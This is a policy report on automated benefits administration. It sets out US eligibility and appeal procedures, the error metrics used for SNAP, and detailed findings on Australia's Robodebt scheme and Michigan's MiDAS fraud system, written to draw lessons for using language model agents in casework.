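# Lessons from Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal for language model agents in benefits casework

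## How a benefits case is decided and where software enters

Benefits agencies hand out public money such as unemployment pay, food assistance and help with childcare costs. The agency decides whether each applicant qualifies and for how much, which is called the eligibility determination. Between 2004 and 2020, agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly pursued large numbers of people for debts or fraud, partly through automated systems. Agencies are now bringing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into the same work.

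In Australia, the Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients from 2015 by income averaging, which assumes that a person earned their yearly income in equal amounts over shorter periods. In Michigan, the unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse nearly 40,000 people of fraud. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put the error rate at 93%. In the Netherlands, the tax administration treated thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters, often over small faults in their paperwork, and demanded that they repay the full sum.

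### From application to determination

Benefits cases follow similar steps across countries, though the rights that go with those steps differ. US federal rules set out most of the steps, which makes a US claim easy to follow.

A worker who has left a job applies for unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose work through no fault of their own. The worker files a claim with a state agency and explains how the job ended. An adjudicator, a caseworker with the legal power to decide the claim, checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the job ended for a reason the law accepts, such as a layoff or the need to care for a sick relative. The agency also writes to the employer, who may reply that the worker quit without good reason or was fired for cause.

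If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends further questions to one or both sides and waits for answers. This fact-finding can take weeks, while an undisputed layoff may need none. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) watched adjudicators do this work in Colorado. They give the example of a claimant who mentions offhand that they worried about staffing and safety at work. Whether this counts as a lawful reason for quitting depends on what the adjudicator asks next. The adjudicator also has a lot of law to apply, since Colorado's labour and employment code alone runs to nearly 400,000 words.

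If all goes smoothly, the first payment arrives two to three weeks after the claim. In 2022, only about half of applicants received benefits.

SNAP, the federal food assistance programme that states run, adds a compulsory interview. An eligibility worker goes through the application with the household and checks documents on residence and income. The state should deliver benefits within 30 days, and the household must prove its eligibility again at intervals of six months to two years or more.

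Federal rules reserve these determinations for "merit staff", civil servants hired on their qualifications and insulated by law from politics. Other federal rules push states to buy their technology from outside suppliers. Ho and colleagues argue that together these rules leave states unsure how much of a determination software may lawfully perform.

### Notice, later checks, recovery and appeal

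Under the federal rule *Notice of adverse action* (eCFR), a state agency must normally write to a household at least 10 days before reducing or ending its SNAP benefits. In the letter, the agency must explain in plain language what it proposes and why. It must also tell the household that it can ask for a hearing and keep its benefits in the meantime, but will have to repay them if it loses. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments.

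After payments start, the agency reviews the case when the household recertifies. It also runs computer matches against other databases, for instance to check income or to find benefits drawn in two states at once. A match can be wrong or out of date, so the notice rule provides for letters asking the household to verify the information it produced.

When a check finds an overpayment, meaning more benefit than the law allows, the next step is to determine who was at fault. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sorts SNAP overpayments into agency errors, inadvertent household errors and intentional violations, and only intentional violations are fraud. A household usually has to repay even when the agency made the mistake, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). In fiscal 2021, states set out to collect over $352 million for household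 errors, $85 million for agency errors and $54 million for fraud, so fraud made up about 11% of the total. An agency can ask the household for repayment or deduct the money from future benefits.

A fraud finding does more damage because it can also bar a person from the programme, so it calls for a separate proceeding. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) directs states to start one, through an administrative hearing or a court, when they have sufficient documentary evidence of an intentional violation. At the hearing, the state must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence". But the State of Connecticut's *Intentional Program Violation* also counts a violation as established when the accused person signs a waiver of the hearing.

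Anyone who disputes a SNAP decision has 90 days to request a hearing (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The hearing official must not have been directly involved in the original decision or be the immediate supervisor of the worker who made it. The household can read its file, bring witnesses and cross-examine the other side. The state must issue a decision within 60 days, setting out the facts, reasons, evidence and regulations behind it. In unemployment insurance, either the worker or the employer can appeal to an administrative law judge.

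Nearly all of these rights depend on the reasons given for the decision. If a letter states a sum and a deadline without a usable explanation, the person who receives it can still appeal but has little idea what to argue.

### Wrongful payment and wrongful denial

An agency can pay money that the law does not allow, or it can make a wrongful denial, which means refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit the person was entitled to. The United States measures both kinds of error in SNAP but attaches financial consequences to only one of the measures.

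The payment error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, excluding small ones, as a share of all benefits issued. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, put it at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, splits the rate into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid. The rate does not measure fraud. For fiscal 2023, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) attributes 57% of the error, by value, to agencies and 42% to claimants. Agencies caused 82% of the underpayments.

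That rate excludes people whom the agency turned away. A separate case and procedural error rate covers denials, suspensions and terminations. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts it at 43.81% nationally for fiscal 2024, with South Dakota at 7% and Georgia at 82%. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar figure as the share of denials that are incorrect, which is too strong because the rate also counts procedural faults such as a defective notice. Some of those households did not qualify anyway, and the rate does not show how many did.

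States with high payment error rates face penalties, and under a new law those at or above 6% will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. States face no penalty for wrongful denials. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, notes that Congress also abolished the bonuses for good performance. A state can therefore improve its official accuracy by turning away doubtful applicants, and CBPP (2026) reports that some states have made access harder for eligible families to lower their error rates. Anyone who buys or tests software against the payment error rate alone will miss the harm to eligible people who are kept from getting benefits.

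### Rules engines, risk scores and language model agents

Benefits casework uses three kinds of software. The first is a rules engine, which is conventional software that applies written eligibility rules, for example by rejecting a household whose income is above the limit for its size. The same input always gives the same output, and a programmer can trace any result back to a particular rule. The result can still be wrong, because the programmers may have misstated the law or the input facts may be false. Programmers have many rules to encode correctly, since Ho and colleagues mention 3,600 separate requirements for assessing unemployment eligibility.

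A risk-scoring model is a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain error or fraud. A high score is a reason to review a file, but it doesn't prove anything about the person in it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. Although the model looks quite accurate, about 85% of the claims it flags are honest.

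A language model agent is a large language model that uses tools to carry out several steps of a case, such as reading the file, querying a wage database, and drafting or even issuing a decision. It can work with free text, such as the claimant's own account of how a job ended, which a rules engine cannot handle unless somebody first converts it into fields and codes. But an agent is less predictable than a rules engine, because the same file can produce different output on different runs. Agencies can combine these types of software, for instance by having an agent collect the facts and a rules engine calculate the amount.

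How much harm software can do depends on how much the agency delegates to it. At the lowest level, software drafts material for an official to use. In the Colorado project, one model suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among them, and a second model drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. At the next level, software flags cases, as when the Social Security Administration uses AI to pick out disability decisions that may contain errors. Software can also recommend an outcome, which an official then accepts or rejects. At the highest level, software decides the case, and the decision takes effect without anyone looking at it.

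These labels can mislead. A fraud flag that freezes a payment until the claimant proves innocence has the effect of a decision, and so does a recommendation that officials approve in seconds without opening the file. The term automated decision-making therefore covers software that in effect settles a case as well as software that formally decides it. A useful test is what happens to the claimant if no official does anything. Even drafting can affect the outcome, because a fact that nobody asks about may never reach the adjudicator.

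### Correlated error

Caseworkers make many mistakes without any such software. The US Department of Labor audits a random 60 to 100 unemployment determinations per state each quarter and scores each out of 100. A determination passes with 95 or more, and a state meets the standard if 75% of its sample passes. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met it 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019. Magesh and colleagues use "benefits roulette" to describe a system in which the outcome may depend more on who is assigned the case than on its facts.

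Software changes the pattern of mistakes. If 100 caseworkers handle 1,000 cases each and each independently gets 5% wrong, they make about 5,000 errors, scattered across the caseload. Some people get too much and others too little, and two people with identical facts may get different answers. If a single system handles all 100,000 cases and its only flaw is one wrong rule that affects a fifth of them, it makes 20,000 errors, all in the same direction. This is called correlated error, where one mistake is repeated in every similar case because the same system handles them all.

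The totals depend on the numbers chosen. A wrong rule that affected 1% of cases would cause only 1,000 errors, far fewer than the caseworkers make. But the caseworkers' errors are independent, so their total stays close to its average. In the example, the standard deviation is the square root of 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 69, so the total would nearly always fall within about 140 of 5,000. Errors from a shared rule don't average out in this way because a single mistake causes all of them.

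Correlated errors do have the advantage that they can be easier to find and fix. If a wrong rule affects a fifth of the caseload, an auditor who draws 100 cases at random can expect about 20 with the same fault, and correcting the rule would prevent it in all future cases. If the rule affects only 1% of cases, the sample has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing none of them, and in a caseload of 100,000 the audit would then miss errors affecting 1,000 people. An auditor who checks decisions against the system's own rule rather than the law will miss the fault however large the sample.

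Appeals are also a poor remedy here, because each one normally corrects a single case. The SNAP rules let a state hear many households together when they dispute only law or policy and not the facts of their cases. These group hearings work fairly well for challenging a wrong rule, but they help only the households that appeal.

Real caseworkers are not fully independent either. They share manuals, training and managers, so a bad instruction from head office can affect all 100 of them, much as a bad rule in software affects every case it handles. But some caseworkers may notice the mistake and object.

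### What the evidence can establish

Most of what outsiders know about the three failures comes from inquiries, auditors and courts. A royal commission can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, so it can work out who knew what and when. But commissions and parliamentary committees are called in after disasters, so their findings don't show how often similar systems work well. Auditors who reopen closed cases can calculate an error rate, but only for those cases. Judges decide whether an agency acted lawfully towards the people before them, but may never do so if the parties settle out of court.

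The evidence on language models is newer and of a different kind. Agencies and vendors publish accounts of their own systems, which explain what a tool is meant to do but seldom show how often it makes mistakes. Researchers also test models on benefits questions with known answers. This lets them count mistakes accurately, but the questions tend to be tidier than a real case file, and the scores go out of date as new models are released. Randomised experiments, in which some caseworkers get AI help and others do not, are the best way to isolate the effect of that help. Comparing trial results with old case records is weaker evidence, because people who know they are in a trial may take more care than usual.

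## Robodebt: what the Australian royal commission found

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to late 2019. The department paid social security benefits through an agency called Centrelink. The department's successor, Services Australia, lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme, including the Online Compliance Intervention.

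In August 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) under Catherine Holmes. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, many of which the lawyers in earlier court cases had never seen. In the final report's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes explains how the scheme worked.

### From data match to debt

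Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. The department had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to supply details of individual payments.

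Robodebt kept the data match and dropped most of the investigation. It worked like this:

1. The system compared the year's earnings in the tax office data with what the person had declared while on benefit.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the income.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period under review.
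4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the system treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department then collected the money. It made deductions from current benefits, set up repayment plans for people who had left benefits, seized tax refunds and used private debt collectors.

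The software was a rules engine. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described it as extremely rigid because it kept applying its rules until a person changed them. Averaging was one of those rules, so the software was working as designed when it produced false debts.

The system also had ordinary bugs that sometimes deleted income people had already declared and could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name differed between the two sets of records. The department launched the online system in full in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and had put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

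Officials had good reason to expect that many people would not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The letters often went to old addresses, since the reviews reached back about five years. Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, because the planned savings depended on people not contacting officers.

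Replying could also be risky. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but the system did not warn them that it would then average that figure and raise a debt. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a person works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000. The job ends, and they spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. They declare everything correctly and receive exactly what the law allows.

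Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and so assigns A$1,000 to each. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The calculation for each fortnight on benefit is then:

0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850. The true overpayment is zero, and a 10% penalty would add another A$585.

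The annual total in this example is correct, but averaging creates a false debt by moving half of the earnings into fortnights when the person earned nothing. The calculation gives the same A$5,850 for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit. That debt is real, but the averaged figure doesn't distinguish the dishonest person from the honest one.

The debt also depended on the dates the employer supplied. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, the system could have assigned A$2,000 to each of those fortnights and nothing to the rest, and no debt would have arisen. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year.

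Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, had a year much like the one in the example. She worked full time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student benefit. Centrelink later averaged her earnings over the whole year and claimed a debt of A$2,754. It sent the letters to an old address (Carney 2019), and she learned of the debt only when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87.

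Few recipients had the steady earnings that averaging assumes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, examined government data for an expert *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% on unemployment or student benefits and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of the people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

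The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts that officers had worked out by hand, and the two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). This figure includes differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing, but it should have stopped anyone from treating the average as a reliable calculation.

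### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act allows income averaging in a few defined circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the earnings had been steady. If a person confirms that they earned the same wage every fortnight, dividing their annual total by 26 is a reasonable way to calculate that wage.

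Robodebt used a fortnightly average of a person's annual income without supporting evidence. Under the law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each particular fortnight. Many different patterns of fortnightly earnings can add up to the same annual total, so the total was no evidence that the person had earned too much in the fortnights when they were on benefit.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government has to establish that a person owes a debt before claiming it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt. That was often impossible. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and the reviews went back years. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. When recipients did not produce the documents, the department treated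 the debt as established, although a missing payslip does not show what somebody earned.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the department did not apply the correct standard of proof, so its decisions had no probative evidence behind them. The penalty had even less basis, because to impose it the department needed grounds to conclude that the person had failed to report a change in income, and it inferred this from the same average.

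Victoria Legal Aid took Amato's case to the Federal Court, and the government conceded shortly before the hearing. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) announced the result on 27 November 2019. Under the court's orders, the decision to claim the debt was invalid because the information before the official could not have satisfied them that Amato owed it. The Canberra Times reported that the government also conceded that the penalty was unlawful. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so no judge had to decide the point after hearing argument. But the flaw in the method was not specific to Amato, and about a week earlier Centrelink staff had already received an internal email instructing them to stop raising debts from averaging alone.

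The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019 on behalf of Katherine Prygodicz and others. The government admitted that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but at first argued that it could keep money collected from people who had in fact been overpaid. In May 2020 it promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging, and it later reduced the unpaid debts to zero. The parties settled the rest of the case in November 2020, on the first day of the trial.

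Justice Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds of about A$751 million. The court also declared that a debt was invalid if it was based solely on averaged tax data and the government had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income.

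Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and thought that ministers and senior officials should have seen that averaging was unreliable. But he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission's documents later made that view much harder to hold.

### The legal advice and the cabinet proposal

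Compliance staff at the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme in June 2014 and wrote that the law did not prevent it. They relied on a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances, and their proposal fell outside them.

A separate department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for the law. Its in-house lawyers advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff warned that the amounts might be wrong. In January 2015 another official there strongly advised against the plan.

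In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received a briefing which recorded that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February. By 3 March officials had written a version for cabinet that did not mention averaging. It contained assurances that no legislation was needed and that the method of calculating overpayments would stay the same, which was false. A cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

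Holmes argues that changing the law would have been awkward because the government would have had to alter, years later, the basis on which people had lawfully received their benefits, and this would have met opposition in parliament and outside it. Leaving out the word "averaging" avoided that opposition. Holmes also criticises Morrison, who knew that the plan still involved averaging and that the earlier advice had called for legislation, for not asking why that advice had disappeared. Beach (2026) quotes this criticism at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

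Lawyers had later chances to stop the scheme. The commission found that the two departments had a practice of leaving legal advice in draft and failing to make sure senior officials saw it. The best-known example, according to Lawyers Weekly, is unfinalised advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. The secretary of the Department of Social Services, its most senior official, said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019. Leaving advice in draft probably made it easier to ignore, since nobody had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

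### Staff warnings, tribunal losses and the Ombudsman

Some staff objected early. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, was uneasy in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without testing. Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. These recollections came years later, but the department's 2014 comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts supports the substance of the complaint.

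The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review a Centrelink decision and replace it, also rejected the method. By the end of May 2017, it had ruled in about 29 cases that averaged tax data could not support a debt. On 8 March 2017, it explicitly found the method unlawful.

The rulings did not change the scheme. Each settled only one person's debt, and neither department had a process for identifying decisions with wider legal consequences and acting on them. As Murphy pointed out, the government could have followed the rulings or appealed to a court to settle the question, but it did neither. The people who won were a small and unrepresentative group, since most recipients lacked the time, knowledge or documents to take a case that far.

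The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017 after heavy press criticism. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, cites the royal commission's findings that the Department of Social Services had obtained new legal advice in 2017 from a lawyer under pressure, and that this advice was wrong. The department misled the Ombudsman by providing it alongside the 2014 advice and falsely claiming that the two conflicted because the scheme had changed in between. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not expose the illegality, and the government then cited it as independent support.

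Ministers meanwhile defended the scheme in public. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the faulty parts of the system but never took delivery of its critical report.

Holmes concludes that by early 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent and that the government should have dropped it or changed it drastically. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

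### Savings targets and cost

The government announced Robodebt in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt was to provide most of the savings. The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times the roughly 60,000 files that officers would have examined for those years under the old method.

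Holmes gives two reasons why officials were wrong to assume that many mismatches meant a large amount of unpaid debt. A mismatch need not be an overpayment, as the arithmetic of averaging shows. Officers had also already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The plan nevertheless projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from its reviews, or an average of about A$1,270 each, including those where the person owed nothing.

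As the government extended the scheme to later years, its projected savings grew to A$4.7 billion. The scheme actually saved A$406 million, according to the news agency AAP. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which removed much of the benefit of automation.

The commission estimated that running, suspending and unwinding the scheme cost A$971.391 million, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a transcript from the day the report was released. After savings, the scheme left the government about A$565.195 million worse off. That estimate dates from 2023, so it excludes the later settlement, which could cost almost as much again.

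### Harm to recipients

The commission found the effects on people "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing". Low-income families received demands for thousands of dollars, sometimes just before Christmas. Many people felt the government had branded them as cheats, although the evidence before the commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule.

Some of those who received demands killed themselves. In 2021 one mother told the Federal Court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she said he did not owe. Murphy read objections to the first settlement from 680 people. Many described severe anxiety and financial hardship, and some had contemplated suicide. Because these people chose to write to the court, their accounts cannot show how common such harm was. In 2026 Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the new settlement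 provides for people bereaved in this way.

### How many people received debts

Carney (2026), citing the royal commission's report, gives a total of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Most other counts are lower, largely because they cover different groups. The lowest covers only people who paid, and the largest count of people includes some whose debts did not depend on income averaging. Press reports give rougher estimates, such as The New Daily's (2026) figure of 450,000 people affected.

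| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 794,000 | Debts, with some people owing more than one | Carney |
| 648,000 | Everyone in the original class action, including people whose debts came from their own payslips or bank statements | Murphy |
| 526,000 | People with debts under the scheme | Carney |
| 433,000 | People against whom the government claimed debts based on averaging | Murphy |
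| 381,000 | People from whom it recovered money for those debts | Murphy |

The gap between 526,000 and 433,000 people is harder to explain. Carney says the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and Murphy gives at least A$1.763 billion in debts. These totals differ by less than 1%, so the two sources are probably describing much the same debts and counting the people differently, but neither explains how.

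Carney also calls the 794,000 debts "legally unfounded and false", which goes further than the evidence on individual cases. A debt based only on averaging was unlawful whatever the person had earned, but some people had been overpaid. Officials later recalculated some debts from payslips and found that some people owed at least as much as the government had recovered from them. The counts therefore show how many people the scheme pursued, but not how many of them owed nothing.

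### The 2025 settlement

The royal commission's documents reopened the class action. Services Australia (2025) explains in its notice to the people affected that Nathan Knox and David Mandell applied in 2024 for permission to appeal against the first settlement, arguing that it had not adequately compensated people for the harm.

Their new claim was misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They would also have had to show that the officials knew it was likely to harm people or recklessly disregarded that risk. Murphy had seen little evidence of this kind of knowledge in 2021.

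The government settled in September 2025 for up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the earlier A$112 million. Of the new settlement, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million is for running the payment scheme and up to A$13.5 million is for legal costs. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation money. Carney puts the total of refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion, but the amounts add up to that only if the A$112 million is included.

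Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and set aside the approval of the first. People who paid towards an averaged debt that was wholly or partly wrong can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the claim harmed them.

Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence. Individual awards can include up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People who became ill because someone close to them died can also seek compensation if a Robodebt claim helped to cause the death. People whose debts were based only on information they supplied themselves receive nothing. About 116,000 people registered for the settlement, and the administrators expect to finish the individual payments by July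 2028.

No court tried the misfeasance claim because the parties settled, but Beach thought it was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme continued although its problems were well known.

### The anti-corruption findings

In a sealed chapter of its report, since released, the royal commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, explaining in June 2024 that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It began an investigation in April 2025.

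In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they had made to its investigators are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

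The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services. AAP reported that Morrison welcomed the result and said that the departments' advice had been wrong and that ministers must be able to rely on what officials tell them. His statement is hard to reconcile with the royal commission's account, in which he had seen the earlier advice and should have asked why it had changed. The anti-corruption commission had to decide only whether conduct met the legal definition of corruption, while the royal commission also asked whether a minister had taken enough care to make sure that the scheme was lawful.

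## Michigan's MiDAS: what the audits and courts found

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Unlike Robodebt, it produced findings of fraud as well as debts. Until August 2015, it could take a case from a mismatch in the records to a seized tax refund without an official reading the file.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money before it ordered MiDAS. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

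### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked comes from a lawsuit by five former claimants. In December 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It was a rules engine. The agency wrote its policies as "logic trees", and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. A typical case went like this:

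1. The system flagged a claim when the wages an employer had reported did not fit the benefits the person had received. Staff could also open a case, for instance after an employer objected to a claim.
2. The system sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to reply, and people who used the post had 14.
3. If no reply came in time, the logic trees required a finding that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Replying did not always help, because some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional.
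4. The system issued the finding, usually at night. It demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on the size of the overpayment.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the system sent a demand with interest added and then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It treated failure to answer a letter as an admission, although people have many innocent reasons for not answering.

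The new questionnaire made people less likely to respond. The older version had warned them that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding and had given some facts about the accusation, but the new one left out both. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended clearer wording, but the agency adopted a form with multiple-choice answers that the software could process.

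Many people also had no reason to look for a letter, because the agency often wrote to them after they had stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her about it. She did not reply, and later testified that she had been deleting the agency's emails. A year after posting the questionnaire, the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address she had left, and the agency collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Michelle Davison phoned the agency and updated her address, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

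The notices that followed were hard to use. Two of them had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither gave a reason for believing the person had acted on purpose. They mentioned the 30-day limit for appeals but not the right to appeal late for good cause. An April 2016 audit found that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

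### Averaged wages and old claims

Some of the mismatches were not real. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, while benefits depended on weekly earnings. CSG recommended spreading the quarter's wages evenly across its weeks when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and the agency adopted this. The same income averaging made Robodebt's debts unreliable.

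The agency appears to have averaged Khadija Cole's wages. Its notice listed the same wages, $733.45, and the same overpayment, $362, for each of 13 weeks. The overpayments totaled $4,706, and the penalty was four times that, $18,824. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the use of averaged wages to show that somebody had worked in a particular week.

The agency also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims made before the system existed. The Detroit Free Press reported in *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017) that a state lawyer told a judge the search went back six years, into the recession, when unusually many people had claimed benefits. The agency said its published totals included these older claims because MiDAS had made the fraud findings between 2013 and 2015. As with Robodebt, searching so far back made outdated addresses and missing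 records more likely.

Data moved from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe may have caused other errors. Government Technology reported that appeal decisions and internal records pointed to faults in this data. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

### Staff who followed the same rules

The contractors argued in court that agency examiners, not the software, had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. The evidence was mixed. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the log showed that the system moved her cases through the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

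The court thought it made little difference whether an examiner or the software made the finding, because examiners had to apply the same logic trees. An examiner who saw that a questionnaire had gone unanswered would reach the same finding as the software. Human review can catch an error only if the reviewer is free to look at the evidence and disagree, and Michigan's rules gave examiners little freedom to do so.

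Some people inside the agency objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to decide that someone had committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, but the department formally found a violation that November.

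The agency also had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings closely. Fraud penalties and interest went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration, and the fund's balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million in December 2016. The legislature then took $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. The share of the fund that came from false findings is unknown.

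### Where the 93% and 85% come from

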